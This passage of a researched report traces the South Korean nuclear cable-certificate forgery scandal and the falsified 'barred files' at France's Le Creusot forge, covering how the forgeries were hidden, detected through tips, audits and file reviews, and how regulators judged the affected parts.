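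JS Cable chose a Korean firm, Saehan TEP, to do the testing. Saehan could not run the accident test, so it sent the work to a Canadian laboratory, RCM Technologies. The laboratory tested six samples, and one passed. JS Cable sent six more, and two passed, but nobody had irradiated those two beforehand. So only one of the twelve samples passed a valid test. Bellona's *South Korea nuke plant operator honcho steps down over forged reactor cabling* (2013) reports the regulator's count of nine failures in twelve, which treats the two unirradiated samples as passes.

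According to Andrews-Speed, KHNP then told KEPCO E&C to make the results acceptable. KEPCO E&C, Saehan and JS Cable agreed to change the Canadian reports so that every sample appeared to meet the standard. They altered both the laboratory's graphs and its stated results. KEPCO E&C, which was responsible for detecting bad certificates, then approved a report it had helped to falsify.

Saehan, the testing firm, also had financial ties to KEPCO E&C, the reviewer. Saehan's top officials and investors included current and former KEPCO E&C employees or their relatives, according to a New York Times article reprinted by The Himalayan Voice (2013). A manufacturer, a testing firm, a design company and a utility had each handled the evidence, but the people best placed to object already knew that the cable had failed.

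The collusion was not obvious at first. When the NSSC's chairman announced the forgery, he blamed an employee of the testing firm, and investigators did not yet know the employee's motive (Kim, 2013, *2 more nuclear reactors pulled out of service*, The Korea Times).

### Two tip-offs

Informants exposed both the forged dedication certificates and the forged cable reports. On 21 September 2012, KHNP received an outside tip about illegal activity among its parts suppliers, according to MIT Technology Review's *How greed and corruption blew up South Korea’s nuclear industry* (2019). The cable case began in late April 2013 with another tip, which The New York Times' *Scandal in South Korea Over Nuclear Revelations* (2013) described as anonymous.

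Bellona reported that the NSSC had been investigating falsified test reports since the beginning of 2013, but the regulator apparently needed the tip to find the cables. Within about a month of the tip, it had obtained the Canadian laboratory's original report and confirmed that the Korean version was false. Japan's ministry had moved much more slowly in the TEPCO case.

### What the review of certificates found

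The government extended its review to test documents for 28 reactors, eight of them new or still under construction. Kim's thesis reproduces the results for ordinary quality certificates, such as material tests and chemical analyses. The last column is for certificates the thesis calls "unidentified", presumably meaning that reviewers could not tell whether they were genuine.

| Reactors | Certificates reviewed | Forged | Not verified |
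|---|---|---|---|
| 20 operating | 21,681 | 247 (1.1%) | 408 (1.9%) |
| 3 newly built | 109,558 | 1,178 (1.1%) | 14,746 (13.5%) |
| 5 under construction | 163,696 | 800 (0.5%) | 45,678 (27.9%) |
| Total | 294,935 | 2,225 (0.8%) | 60,832 (20.6%) |

The reviewers also examined 2,699 qualification reports, which show that equipment would survive an accident or an earthquake. They found 62 forgeries, 30 at the operating reactors and 32 at the other eight. The combined totals for the two kinds of document match those that the government announced in October 2013 and The Korea Herald reported: 277 forgeries among 22,712 documents for the operating reactors, and 2,010 forgeries for the other eight.

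The low overall rate of forgery may understate the problem. At the reactors under construction, reviewers failed to verify 57 certificates for every one they found to be forged. If forgeries were as common among the unverified certificates as among the rest, there would be nearly 600 more of them. The true number could be higher, because a forged certificate is harder to trace to an issuer than a genuine one. For the 20 operating reactors, the review covered only replacement parts bought over the previous ten years, so it left out the certificates for most of the original equipment.

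Forgery was also more common for harder tests. Of the reports on performance in accident conditions, 6.6 percent were false, compared with 1.3 percent of the reports on earthquake tests.

Nuclear Monitor reports later figures from the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, the regulator's technical body, which do not separate operating reactors from new ones. The institute found 2,114 falsified test reports and 62 falsified qualification reports. It could not verify, or found unclear, another 3,408 test reports and 53 qualification reports. These unresolved reports are far fewer than the 60,832 doubtful certificates, perhaps because reviewers had traced most of those by then or because the institute counted differently.

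Industrial Info Resources' *South Korea Selects Lloyd's Register to Review Possible Forged Nuclear Certificates* reported that the utility KHNP would work with Lloyd's Register, a British inspection company, to decide which certificates were forgeries. An outside partner was a sensible precaution because prosecutors were accusing KHNP staff of collusion.

### New cable, lost power and prison terms

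The NSSC judged the cables unreliable in an accident and ordered KHNP to replace them. It stopped two reactors, kept a third from restarting after maintenance and withheld the operating licence of a fourth. Ten of the country's 23 reactors were then out of service for various reasons, just before the summer peak in demand. The government ordered a national energy-saving campaign.

KHNP bought new cable from another Korean manufacturer. The rules did not require a new accident test because the design matched one that had passed in 1995, but KHNP ran the test anyway with an inspector present, and the cable passed. Shin Kori 1 and 2 restarted in January 2014. The second unit had reportedly been idle for 228 days.

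KHNP retested the JS Cable product it had already installed at Shin Kori 3 and 4. The cable failed both the flame test and the accident test, according to World Nuclear News' *Recabling delays Shin Kori start ups* (2013), so the forgery had hidden a real defect.

KHNP sued JS Cable and others for about 400 billion won over those two reactors. According to Baek's *Delay in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Due to Defective Parts*, the courts accepted about 100 billion won of this as damage but awarded only 13.5 billion, because the supply contracts limited liability to the contract value. The limit applied even to deliberate wrongdoing. The courts also refused to attribute the construction delay to the cable, since KHNP had found defects in other parts after replacing it.

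Prosecutors had indicted 100 people by October 2013, including a former chief executive of KHNP, according to World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal*. Courts eventually sentenced 68 people to a total of 253 years in prison, according to MIT Technology Review, though these totals include bribery cases unrelated to the certificates. A JS Cable adviser received ten years.

The government dismissed the heads of KHNP and KEPCO E&C and planned to bar retired officials of public energy companies from working for those companies' subcontractors for three years. The NSSC opened a channel for informants in June 2013, and an amended law gave it more power over the supply chain in 2014. Andrews-Speed writes that before the amendment, the nuclear safety law did not cover the standard of parts, so selling substandard ones was not illegal. In a 2015 thesis, Kim describes the rules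 as well organised and blames a shortage of inspectors and the testers' lack of independence, but Kim may be describing the law as amended.

After the first scandal, the government promised a ten-year ban on suppliers that forged documents, but in February 2013 KHNP banned them for six months.

### What would have stopped the forgeries

If certification bodies had sent their certificates straight to KHNP, the fuse and fan suppliers could not have forged them so easily, because the body the suppliers named had none to send. Direct delivery would not have been enough for the cables, because KHNP staff knew about the failed tests and wanted a different result. The Canadian report would have had to go to someone outside the purchase as well, such as the regulator. It would also have had to come from the laboratory that ran the test, because Saehan would presumably have confirmed the altered report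 as genuine.

Making testers independent of the companies that pay them has wider support. About 2,500 private bodies competed to issue ordinary quality certificates, and Kim argues that this let suppliers put pressure on them. The thesis recommends stricter standards to reduce the number of testers. But the Canadian laboratory also worked for a client that wanted a pass, and it still reported the failures. KHNP, the obvious alternative payer, asked for the results to be changed. A separate payer would have helped with the cables only if it had no interest in getting them installed on time.

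An independent laboratory would have caught the bad cable by retesting it, no matter who was colluding, provided that the laboratory picked its own samples and reported to the regulator. The radiation, heat and steam tests take about four weeks in total, far less than the 228 days that Shin Kori 2 lost. But nobody could retest every part in a reactor, and a sound fuse would pass even if its certificate was forged. Retesting therefore makes most sense for the few parts that must work in an accident, and confirming certificates directly with their issuers makes most sense for the hundreds of thousands of others.

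Routine audits can find forgeries too. After the cable scandal, the energy ministry's auditor found seven more false certificates from four suppliers, according to Eco-Business' *Audit finds fake certificates for parts in nuclear plants*. Informants remained important, though, and the result could depend on whom they told. In 2015 Kim Min-kyu, a sales manager at the parts maker Hyosung, reported bid-rigging and transformers with expired safety licences through the company's internal reporting system. Hyosung fired him. He then went to the competition regulator, which referred the case to prosecutors, who in 2018 charged six employees of Hyosung and another supplier with collusion.

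## How the false files at Le Creusot came to light, 2005 to 2016

According to Areva, EDF and the French regulator ASN, tests on steel raised doubts about the Le Creusot forge in 2014 and early 2015. An outside audit in summer 2015 missed the false records, but a second phase of the audit found them in the forge's own files in early 2016. None of the three organisations mentioned an informant, whereas informants exposed the false records at TEPCO and in South Korea. The three disagree about who should get the credit for the discovery.

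France's High Committee for Transparency and Information on Nuclear Safety (HCTISN) set up a group to trace the history of the reactor vessel at Flamanville 3. The committee's chair, Marie-Pierre Comets, told the OPECST hearing of October 2016 that the group had struggled to get information about the chronology. The group relied largely on old letters that ASN supplied.

### Ten years of warnings

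The first of the regulator's warnings about Creusot Forge went to EDF on 16 December 2005, according to *Manufacturing quality at Creusot Forge* (2017), ASN's introduction to its published correspondence. Nuclear Engineering International gives the date as 12 December. ASN was created in 2006, so its predecessor wrote the letter. Laponche (2018), in *Commentaire sur le projet de décision de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire*, a submission opposing approval of the Flamanville vessel, quotes the regulator as saying it had recently found "numerous deviations" at the forge. The regulator also announced an inspection.

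A second letter, in May 2006, mentioned "numerous incidents" and "discrepancies during inspections", according to Unearthed's *Leaked letters show Hinkley-builder EDF warned over faulty nuclear parts* (2017), which drew on copies obtained by the radio station France Inter. The station also reported that the head of the regulator had told EDF, "Your supplier has big problems."

The regulator sent a third letter on 22 September 2006. Areva bought the forge that month, according to an inspection report on Géorisques, a French government site about industrial hazards. The forge had three owners between 2003 and 2008, and ASN's chair, Pierre-Franck Chevet, later said that joining Areva had not necessarily changed anything there.

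After the letters became public, the French anti-nuclear group Observatoire du nucléaire accused ASN of having kept quiet for years about "criminal practices" at the forge, according to WISE International, another campaign group. The quoted passages don't support this accusation, because they describe deviations and incidents that inspectors could see, not altered results. But they show that the regulator had good reason to examine the forge more closely ten years before anyone searched its files.

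ASN counted 49 inspections at Le Creusot between 2005 and April 2017, some of them after the discovery. It chose six letters to publish. None of them dates from 2007 to 2011, and two were sent in June and November 2012. ASN's Rémy Catteau told the hearing that the forge's many deviations had occurred mainly between 2012 and 2015.

This run of deviations may partly reflect better reporting. Dominique Minière, the EDF executive in charge of its power stations, said that in 2012 the forge had stopped putting its production managers in charge of quality control. He thought this was why the falsification seemed to stop that year, though he was cautious because most of the files had not yet been read. Inspectors who no longer answered to the production manager would also be more likely to declare deviations, so ASN would have seen more of them even if the work had not become worse.

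### Excess carbon in the Flamanville vessel

French rules issued in 2005 required manufacturers to test parts in more places than before (ASN, *Background to the discovery of the anomaly affecting the Flamanville EPR reactor*, 2015). On 21 August 2006 ASN, the French nuclear regulator, asked Areva how it would prove that the steel in the top and bottom of the new Flamanville reactor vessel was uniform. Areva replied on 27 November that its qualification files would deal with this. By then the forge had cast and finished the top. ASN sent Areva a reminder in July 2007.

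Areva had evidence of a problem that year, when it analysed shavings from the discs that would become the two parts. Two samples from the top contained 0.265 and 0.277 percent carbon. The normal figure is about 0.2 percent, according to Yves Marignac of the consultancy WISE-Paris. Areva put both values in its qualification file, but the attached test report described the results as compliant. Laponche takes this from the HCTISN group's report, which commented that the values could have raised questions in 2007. WISE International's claim that Areva carried out no analysis for seven years is therefore wrong, but Areva did not act on the results.

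In 2013 further tests gave impact energies of around 45 joules, below the required 60. According to the HCTISN report, Areva told neither EDF nor ASN. EDF installed the vessel in the reactor building in January 2014. ASN did not know about the low results when it gave permission, though the Observatoire du nucléaire blames it for allowing the installation.

In late 2014, Areva finally reported to ASN that samples had absorbed little energy in impact tests. They came from a vessel top similar to Flamanville's that the forge had made for a planned American reactor. The forge had not cut away enough of the carbon-rich zone when it made the Flamanville parts, according to ASN's *Flamanville 3 EPR reactor pressure vessel anomaly* (2017). ASN announced the problem on 7 April 2015. Catteau called it one deviation too many, and ASN asked Areva to examine the forge's past practices thoroughly.

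Investigators found the falsified records because of problems with the vessel, but its own manufacturing files apparently contained no falsifications. Laurent Thieffry, who ran the Flamanville project for EDF, told the hearing that reviewers had reread the files for the top and bottom and found no irregularity. Areva had misjudged the vessel's steel and then withheld bad results from its customer, and a search for altered entries would not reveal either failure.

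### Doubts about the tensile tests

Early in 2015 a second problem emerged in the forge laboratory's tensile tests, which stretch steel samples until they break. Areva described it as irregular use of the testing machines, and EDF's *Revue des dossiers de fabrication Creusot Forge* (2017) dates the deficient tests to between 2009 and 2014.

AREVA's *Quality status update* (2016) says the company's own quality department detected anomalies in the forge's manufacturing records. Minière, however, told the hearing that the audits arose partly from the Flamanville vessel but above all from tensile tests by CEIDRE, EDF's centre for manufacturing and metallurgy, on equipment that the forge had delivered or was about to deliver. Both accounts could be true, and it is hard to say which company was first because neither dated its finding.

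The CEIDRE tests gave EDF new readings from the steel, which it could compare with the forge's figures. By October 2016, Areva was repeating nearly 4,000 tensile tests to check the values.

Areva launched an audit of the forge in April 2015. ASN and EDF both say they asked for it, and ASN's record includes a letter dated 21 April. Minière said EDF had wanted a "truth" operation whatever the consequences.

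### The first audit

Areva hired Lloyd's Register Apave, an inspection company, to do the audit. Its auditors interviewed staff and made checks in June and July 2015, and Areva received their report in September. The anti-nuclear group Sortir du nucléaire later obtained the report from ASN through a freedom of information request, and De Clercq summarised it for Reuters.

The auditors judged that work at the forge since 2010 had been "generally well-organized and controlled", but they could not reach an overall conclusion about the years before that. They noted that the forge's internal audits had produced more than 40 negative findings every year from 2011 to 2014. The forge had not properly investigated the root causes of these findings and kept missing its own targets for closing them. The auditors warned that managers might be failing to recognise wider problems.

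ASN received the audit's conclusions in October and rejected the audit as insufficient. In a notice the following May, ASN (2016) explained that the review was "relatively superficial" and went back only to 2010. Investigators later found irregularities in parts made as far back as 1965, so the audit covered about a tenth of the relevant period.

The auditors also missed falsification within the years they did examine, so covering a longer period would not have been enough. The forge was altering results until 2012, and many of the deficient tensile tests took place after 2010. The auditors probably missed this because of their method, since Areva's account suggests that the audit included inspection of the manufacturing files only from its second phase. Interviews and procedures can show whether a forge has a sensible system for recording test results, but not whether a particular result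 is true.

The auditors deserve credit for admitting that they could not vouch for the earlier years, since a vaguer report might have closed the matter. Areva says this gap led it to extend the review. ASN says that at the end of 2015 it asked Areva to go back to at least 2004, when the forge made the first parts for the new reactor type being built at Flamanville. EDF dates the start of the second phase to November. The forge had stopped work by December, according to World Nuclear News' *ASN sets conditions for Creusot Forge restart*, although Nuclear Engineering International dates the halt in commercial production to late 2016.

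### Two bars in the margin

Areva gave the second phase to Lloyd's Register Apave as well. This time the work included the forge's manufacturing files, and in early 2016 the inspectors found several conflicting documents for the same test on the same part. Some of the documents were marked with two parallel bars.

Bernard Fontana explained this to the OPECST hearing a week after taking over Areva NP, the Areva company that owned the forge. World Nuclear News' *Framatome enhances its capacity for reactor internals* (2026) mentions that he now runs EDF. Forge staff called these files *dossiers barrés*, "barred files". According to Catteau, a double bar in the margin meant that a file contained deviations the forge had withheld from EDF and the regulator.

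Areva then interviewed current and former employees to confirm the practice and learn more about it. They could explain the bars, whose meaning was not clear from the documents alone. Fontana also appealed to employees and pensioners to come forward with what they knew. For decades, staff had omitted or changed chemical and mechanical values, failed to keep traceable records of forging steps, and left breaches of the forge's internal specifications undeclared. Fontana attributed many cases to a lack of rigour but described a few as serious breaches, such as writing different values on the documents used for acceptance.

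The bars suggest that the people who used them wanted to be able to find the true record again, which a forge might need if it later faced a complaint about a part. Their use of the bars also means that they knew the submitted file was incomplete or wrong. Minière reported that those interviewed had not necessarily realised what the consequences might be.

The mark made the search much easier. In April 2016 Areva went through more than 9,000 files at the forge and in its archives, covering nuclear and other customers, and found 430 marked with bars. Of these, 283 were for nuclear components, a little under 5 percent of the roughly 6,000 nuclear files. The share among the other files was about the same, so the forge apparently treated its nuclear customers like the rest.

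### Why the published figures differ

Areva, EDF and ASN published several other totals in 2016. ASN's May notice mentioned parts, while its later list, *Areva NP's Creusot Forge Plant*, counted irregularities.

| Date | Who gave the figure | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2016 | Areva, in a report to ASN | About 400 parts made since 1965, about 50 of them apparently in service in French nuclear plants |
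| After 19 July 2016 | ASN, from Areva's findings | 87 irregularities in operating French reactors, 20 for Flamanville 3, 1 in a steam generator for Gravelines 5, 4 in transport packagings |
| 23 September 2016 | AREVA | 87 irregularities in operating French reactors |
| 25 October 2016 | Areva and EDF, at the OPECST hearing | 430 marked files, 283 of them nuclear; 88 irregularities in operating French reactors and 19 for Flamanville 3 |

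Much of the difference arises because some figures count irregularities and others count components or files. One component can have several irregularities. The 19 at Flamanville 3, for example, affected 12 components. Many of the 283 marked nuclear files concerned components for other countries, so there are fewer French irregularities than files.

The change from 87 to 88 is probably trivial. The figures for operating reactors and Flamanville 3 total 107 in both ASN's list and the October testimony, so someone may have moved one irregularity between the groups.

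In May 2016 Areva said it had found nothing that jeopardised the mechanical integrity of the parts, as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Shortcomings identified in Le Creusot quality checks*. On 1 June it said it had analysed two-thirds of the findings and reached the same view, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Areva also extended the audit to its factories at Saint-Marcel and Jeumont, and by October it had found nothing there equivalent to the problems at Le Creusot.

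### The files without bars

In July 2016, Areva learned that it could no longer treat the marked files as a complete list of the problem. Reviewers had looked at some files without bars and found similar deviations.

The most serious case concerned a steam generator that EDF was about to install in reactor 5 at Gravelines, on the north coast. The forge had made the part in the early 2010s. The internal file recorded impact energies below the legal minimum, but the submitted file gave higher values that passed. EDF did not install the generator, and the reactor stayed shut while EDF waited for another one.

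Each organisation again gave a different account. Fontana said that Areva had checked a sample of unmarked files. Minière said that EDF had reread all the files for the Gravelines generators because of the many questions about Le Creusot. Catteau said that the irregularities emerged from Areva's investigations after a request by ASN. These accounts are compatible, and the companies were working closely together by then. EDF's account adds a useful detail, because reading the whole file for a part can reveal an altered result even when no mark points to it.

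It is unclear why some altered files carried bars and others did not. Employees may have used the mark inconsistently, or some may have preferred to leave no sign. In either case, the 283 marked nuclear files were only a minimum, and the bars no longer reliably showed which files needed attention.

In September Areva therefore widened the review to all the forge's manufacturing files for nuclear components, about 6,000 of them, starting with those for operating reactors. Reviewers had found the marked files by looking for two lines, but they would have to go through the rest almost page by page. Chevet expected this to take another year or two. Fontana told the hearing that he expected to find more of the same practices.

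### Why the earlier checks had missed them

Chevet was unusually frank for a regulator in admitting that no layer of control had detected the apparent falsification. At the same hearing, he and Minière gave some of the reasons why the controls had missed it.

Thieffry said EDF kept its own inspectors at the forge permanently, as it did at Areva's main factories. According to Minière, they checked only that the values in the test reports Areva gave them met the code and that the forge's quality system was in order, so an altered report would pass.

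The forge's own laboratory ran the tests, which Chevet thought made the results easier to change. He also argued that a regulator cannot find documents that people are hiding without powers close to those of a court, including the power to search premises. He did not see how an independent administrative authority could take over a court's role.

Chevet's argument is only partly convincing. ASN could already inspect factories and their documents, and Chevet pointed out that manufacturers have to archive original test reports, so they are accessible at any time. Areva's reviewers found the marked files on the forge's premises and in its archives. Forge staff might well have refused to show them to an ASN inspector, or removed them first, but asking for the original test report on a randomly chosen part would at least have forced them to hide something. Chevet did not describe any earlier inspection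 at which ASN had tried this.

Inspectors from France, Britain, the United States, Canada, China and Finland jointly inspected the forge from 28 November to 2 December 2016, after the false files had been discovered. They found evidence that people were still using correction fluid on documents, although the forge had banned it, according to a British regulator's report quoted by WISE International. They concluded that the safety culture fell short of what regulators expect from a major nuclear supplier.

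### How much credit the audits deserve

The second phase of the audit found the marked files, which no earlier inspection or audit had found. That phase would probably not have taken place if ASN had accepted the first report. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, who chaired the hearing, believed the problems would have stayed hidden without ASN. According to a transcript published by the Assemblée nationale, ASN's head later told a parliamentary inquiry that possible falsifications had come to light after ASN asked for an audit.

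This is partly right, but ASN made its request nearly ten years after the first warning letter. In the meantime, people had measured the steel. The excess carbon and suspect tensile tests gave ASN and EDF physical evidence that the forge's assurances were unreliable, and they pressed for a thorough search only after that. The 2005 rules on testing also helped.

The auditors were also lucky that forge staff had kept the true results and had often marked the files that contained them. At Sellafield, the same kind of search would probably have found no second version. Even at Le Creusot, the auditors could have missed a result in both phases of the audit if a technician had invented it and left no other record of the test. The repeated tensile tests could catch such cases, but only for steel that Areva still had.

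### The criminal investigation

Before the October 2016 hearing, ASN had reported the facts to the public prosecutor under Article 40 of the French code of criminal procedure, which requires officials to pass on evidence of a crime. In December the Paris prosecutor opened an investigation into suspected falsification of documents at Le Creusot, as De Clercq reported.

At the hearing, Marignac wanted to know why EDF was asking Areva to help show that there was no problem, instead of denouncing its supplier as companies in other industries would. He also wondered why the government's fraud-control office did not seem to be involved. Minière replied that, apart from any criminal proceedings, EDF's relationship with Areva was contractual. He said Areva owed EDF working equipment and would have to replace anything EDF could not install. Fontana said that he had disciplined the most senior person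 involved, whom he did not name, and that his priority was to get the problems into the open.

The outcome in France is much less clear than in South Korea. The investigation opened in December 2016, but its present status is not well documented, and it is uncertain whether prosecutors have charged anyone or closed the case.

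## What the Le Creusot files hid and how the parts were judged, 2016 to 2019

In October 2016, Rémy Catteau of ASN went through three of the forge's files at the parliamentary hearing, each for a steam generator ordered for an EDF reactor. The figures come from the OPECST transcript. Streibig (2018) added the measurements for Fessenheim in a report for ASN, *Analyse des conséquences de l’anomalie de chutage de la virole basse*.

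| Steam generator for | Requirement | What the forge measured or did | What the submitted file gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravelines 5 | At least 60 joules in impact tests | 42, 42 and 165 joules | 98, 120 and 165 joules |
| Flamanville 3 | Crop 22% | Cropped 10% | 23% |
| Fessenheim 2 | Cut 510 mm from the top after the third forging step | Made no cut at that step | The normal process, with no sign of a missing cut |

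### Three steam generators

The Gravelines file is the clearest falsification, because two failing results were changed to passing ones and the third was left unchanged. The changes also made the steel look more uniform, since they reduced the ratio of the highest result to the lowest from four to less than two. The original spread might have led an engineer to ask whether the steel varied from place to place. The true results average 83 joules, so a report that gave only the average would have looked satisfactory without any false numbers.

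At Flamanville 3, the short crop affected the lower shell of one steam generator. Until July 2016, the documents ASN had received showed no sign of a problem. Laurent Thieffry of EDF told the hearing that reviewers found the short crop when they reread the generator's whole file. That file was among the first three they had finished, out of 93 for Flamanville components from the forge.

In December 2008 the forge cast a hollow 95-tonne ingot for the Fessenheim 2 lower shell and worked it in several steps. After the third step the piece should have been 5,820 millimetres long, ready for workers to cut 510 millimetres from the top. It measured only 5,320 millimetres, so the cut would have left it about half a metre too short. The case began with an internal incident note that honestly recorded the problem and concluded that production should continue.

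Part of the carbon-rich top of the ingot therefore stayed in the shell, and the forge told neither EDF nor ASN. ASN certified the finished generator on 1 February 2012, and EDF installed it that year. According to *Virole basse 335 de Fessenheim 2* (2018), an opinion by ASN's technical adviser IRSN, the manufacturer declared the part compliant despite knowing it had not followed the approved process.

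The submitted files showed three passing test results, a crop slightly larger than required and a shell made in the usual way. Every entry was present and within its limits, so reading the files more carefully would not have revealed a problem.

Other records would have revealed the problems. The original test report immediately shows that the Gravelines figures were false. At Fessenheim, the incident note is enough on its own, and the forge's dimension records also contain the evidence. Areva later used those records to calculate that only about 150 millimetres had been removed from the top of the shell: 120 as an offcut, 20 by the saw and 10 by machining. An inspector who had asked in 2009 for the length of the piece before and after the cut could have found the same difference.

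### How many files an inspector would have had to open

Random sampling could have exposed the practice with few files if the inspector could recognise a false one. Suppose a share p of the files are false and the inspector recognises a false file with probability d. A file picked at random then leads to a discovery with probability pd. The chance that n independent picks all fail to do so is (1 − pd)^n, so the chance of catching at least one false file is 1 − (1 − pd)^n.

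As an illustration, take the 283 marked nuclear files among roughly 6,000, which makes p about 4.7 percent.

| Chance of recognising a false file (d) | Files needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one | False files found by reading all 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 62 | 283 |
| 0.5 | about 126 | about 142 |
| 0.1 | about 630 | about 28 |
| 0.01 | more than the archive holds | about 3 |
| 0 | no number is enough | 0 |

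In a case like Gravelines, d is close to 1 for an inspector who compares the internal file with the submitted one, and close to 0 for an inspector who reads only the submitted file. This explains the forge's long success at concealment better than a shortage of visits does. ASN's inspectors carried out 49 inspections, but if they had no means of recognising a false result, ten times as many would have done no better.

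By the same arithmetic, if an inspector opens 100 random files, would recognise any false one and finds none, then fewer than 3 percent of all the files are false, at 95 percent confidence. If the inspector would recognise only half of the false files, the limit doubles to about 6 percent. If d, the chance of recognising a false file, is unknown, a clean sample sets no limit on the share of files that are false.

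Finding one false file is also much easier than finding them all. An inspector who misses half of them can still find one in an afternoon or a week of reading, and one is enough to justify a full search. But the same inspector would miss about 141 of the 283 in a full search.

The figure of 283 files only approximates the true number of false files, since the marks did not match them exactly. The formula also assumes that the inspector chooses files at random from the whole archive. If the forge picks the files, or if the sample stops at 2010 as the first audit did, the inspector learns little about the rest of the archive.

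### Reading the whole archive

Areva needed to know which reactors had which problems, so it had to go beyond sampling. About 180 people worked on the full review, digitising and inspecting the files, analysing doubtful entries and classifying deviations.

The review of Le Creusot's manufacturing files covered much more than falsification. According to ASN's *Review of manufacturing files for components produced on the Le Creusot sites* (2017), it was to detect any departure from the technical code the manufacturer had chosen, the plant's internal requirements, or the contract and regulations in force when the forge made the part. By September 2017 it had found 601 deviations for the first twelve reactors, an average of fifty each. The 2016 investigations had found 89 irregularities in EDF's entire operating fleet.

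Some of this increase must come from the broader definition, since a breach of an internal procedure now counted even if nobody had hidden it. ASN's total does not separate concealed deviations from the rest, so it does not measure how much the forge falsified. It does suggest that reviewers had found only a small part of what was wrong with the files by following the bars in the margin.

ASN used its control over restarts to keep the review moving. Reactors stop regularly for refuelling, and from September 2017 EDF had to submit the review results for each reactor at least two months before its planned restart, so that ASN could decide whether to allow it. ASN also told EDF to extend the review to cast parts and to important non-nuclear components from the Le Creusot sites.

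In July 2018 the reactor company, by then called Framatome, announced that it had finished identifying and characterising the deviations in all 1,925 records for forgings in French reactors. It had so far found no part unfit for service, according to Power Magazine's *Records Analysis Complete at Le Creusot Forge, Nuclear Parts Production Ramped Up*. ASN had reviewed some of the reports and consented to the operation of 31 reactors.

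Areva, which had made the parts, was the first to judge each deviation. EDF had its own metallurgy centre check Areva's evaluations, and by May 2016 EDF had decided that 87 of the 88 irregularities then known in its operating reactors did not affect safety. ASN and IRSN started with the 23 cases that looked most serious. They cleared 21, continued to assess a generator at Bugey 4, and kept Fessenheim 2 shut.

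That arrangement gave several engineers a chance to disagree, though they were less independent of one another than they look. In December 2017 EDF, which wanted to run the reactors, agreed to take control of the reactor business that was evaluating the old files. ASN and IRSN were the only reviewers with no commercial interest in the outcome.

### Eleven inspectors from six countries

The forge had also supplied parts for reactors abroad. In late 2016, ASN led a joint inspection of the forge with three French inspectors, two each from Britain, China and the United States, and one each from Canada and Finland. According to ASN's *Multinational inspection of AREVA NP in its Creusot Forge plant*, the inspection was meant to examine how Areva was reviewing the files and what the forge had changed in its organisation and safety culture. The inspectors read documents, interviewed staff and watched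 forging work.

The two Americans also looked at what the marked files meant for reactors at home. Kendzia and Ortega-Luciano (2017), in *Trip Report*, counted four marked files for parts sold to American plants: steam generators at Beaver Valley 1 and V.C. Summer, a vessel head at Arkansas Nuclear One 2 and a pressurizer at Millstone 2. They read six discrepancy notices from these files:

- The steel of the Arkansas vessel head contained less aluminium and nickel than the forge's specification required, though it met the American code.
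- The forge had heat-treated two shells of the Millstone pressurizer a third time, which its procedure did not allow. The American code sets no limit on the number of treatments.
- Workers had pressed three shells for the Summer steam generators into a round shape at the wrong temperature, one too hot and two too cold. The forge heated them afterwards to relieve stress.

None of the six notices concerned Beaver Valley. Areva considered every discrepancy acceptable, and the inspectors found its reasoning sound.

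Breaches like these may well be harmless, and most of them concern the forge's own rules. But in all six cases Areva relied partly on mechanical tests that the part had passed, and the Gravelines file shows that a passing result from Le Creusot could be made up. The trip report mentions no new tests on the steel. In Areva's favour, staff had recorded in these files what went wrong, so the results in them are more believable than those in a submitted file that records no problems.

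When NRC inspectors returned in March 2019, they listed 28 deviation notices among the documents they reviewed. Framatome was referring deviations to its customers when it could not judge them itself, and Westinghouse had nearly finished evaluating its share and had found no safety concern so far. Inspectors can use such a sample to check whether Framatome evaluated the known deviations sensibly, but they can learn little from it about whether the reviewers had missed any. To find missed deviations, they would have had to open files that Framatome considered clean.

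### Forging the shell again

The Fessenheim shell needed more than an evaluation on paper, because nobody knew the properties of the steel at its top. Areva could not cut a sample from the installed shell, so it made two replicas and destroyed them instead. Streibig's report describes the procedure:

1. The forge cast two new ingots to the original chemical specification. It forged them in the way it had actually made the Fessenheim shell, and not according to the theoretical dimensions.
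2. It removed as little as possible from the top of each, to keep as much of the suspect metal as it could.
3. Laboratories tested samples from the foot of the replicas and compared the results with the original acceptance tests, to check that the new steel behaved like the old.
4. EDF examined the surface of the installed shell, and Areva compared it with the replicas to establish which way up the shell was. The suspect metal turned out to be at the weld to the shell above.
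5. Laboratories mapped the carbon in the suspect zone and tested the strength and toughness of samples from it.
6. Engineers assumed that the zone contained a crack and calculated whether the worst sudden temperature change would make it spread.

The carbon-rich zone extended no more than 150 millimetres below the weld. French welding rules allowed up to 0.35 percent carbon, and Areva accepted that a higher figure would rule the shell out. High carbon can also make steel crack as a weld cools, but two tests designed to provoke such cracks produced none. On the real generator, EDF used ultrasound to search for flaws as small as 5 by 30 millimetres near the inner wall, and IRSN agreed that the method could find them.

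The longest argument was about the steel's reference temperature. Steel like this is tough when warm and brittle when cold. The French design code gives a curve of minimum toughness, which engineers position using a reference temperature measured on the steel in question. The higher the reference temperature, the sooner the steel becomes brittle as it cools. Areva used the value from the shell's original acceptance tests, which were done on ordinary metal. It then ran 110 toughness tests on suspect metal from the second replica. All the results met the curve's minimum, so Areva saw no need to measure the suspect metal's reference temperature.

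IRSN was not satisfied. In impact tests on the first replica, the temperature at which the steel turned brittle had differed by 45 °C between the suspect zone and ordinary metal. Carbon varied around each ring and between replicas, yet all 110 toughness tests used samples from a single replica. Several samples from the other replica had also broken along the boundaries between the metal's grains at 0 °C, which IRSN did not expect in steel that had never been exposed to radiation. It asked for reference temperatures from both replicas before ASN reinstated the certificate, and gave Areva six months to explain the fractures.

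However many samples are tested, replicas represent the original only if the forge's account of how it made the original is true. There was good reason to believe the account in this case, because it came from an internal note that counted against the forge and from dimensions that agreed with the note. If someone had also falsified the internal file, Areva might have tested two replicas that were made differently from the original shell.

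It also matters who runs the tests. The HCTISN group tracing the history of the Flamanville 3 vessel visited the laboratory in Erlangen, Germany, that was testing samples from the vessel's replicas. The group found that staff could trace every sample from cutting to testing, and that three people from the inspection company Apave were always present. The forge's own laboratory had no such supervision when it produced the Gravelines results.

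### Twenty months without a certificate

EDF shut Fessenheim 2 down on 13 June 2016, and ASN suspended the generator's certificate on 18 July. ASN could legally do this without showing that the steel was bad. A 1926 decree required the manufacturer to specify the materials, and ASN normally accepted compliance with the design code as sufficient proof. Because the missing cut broke the code, Areva could no longer rely on compliance as proof and had to show separately that the shell was fit for service.

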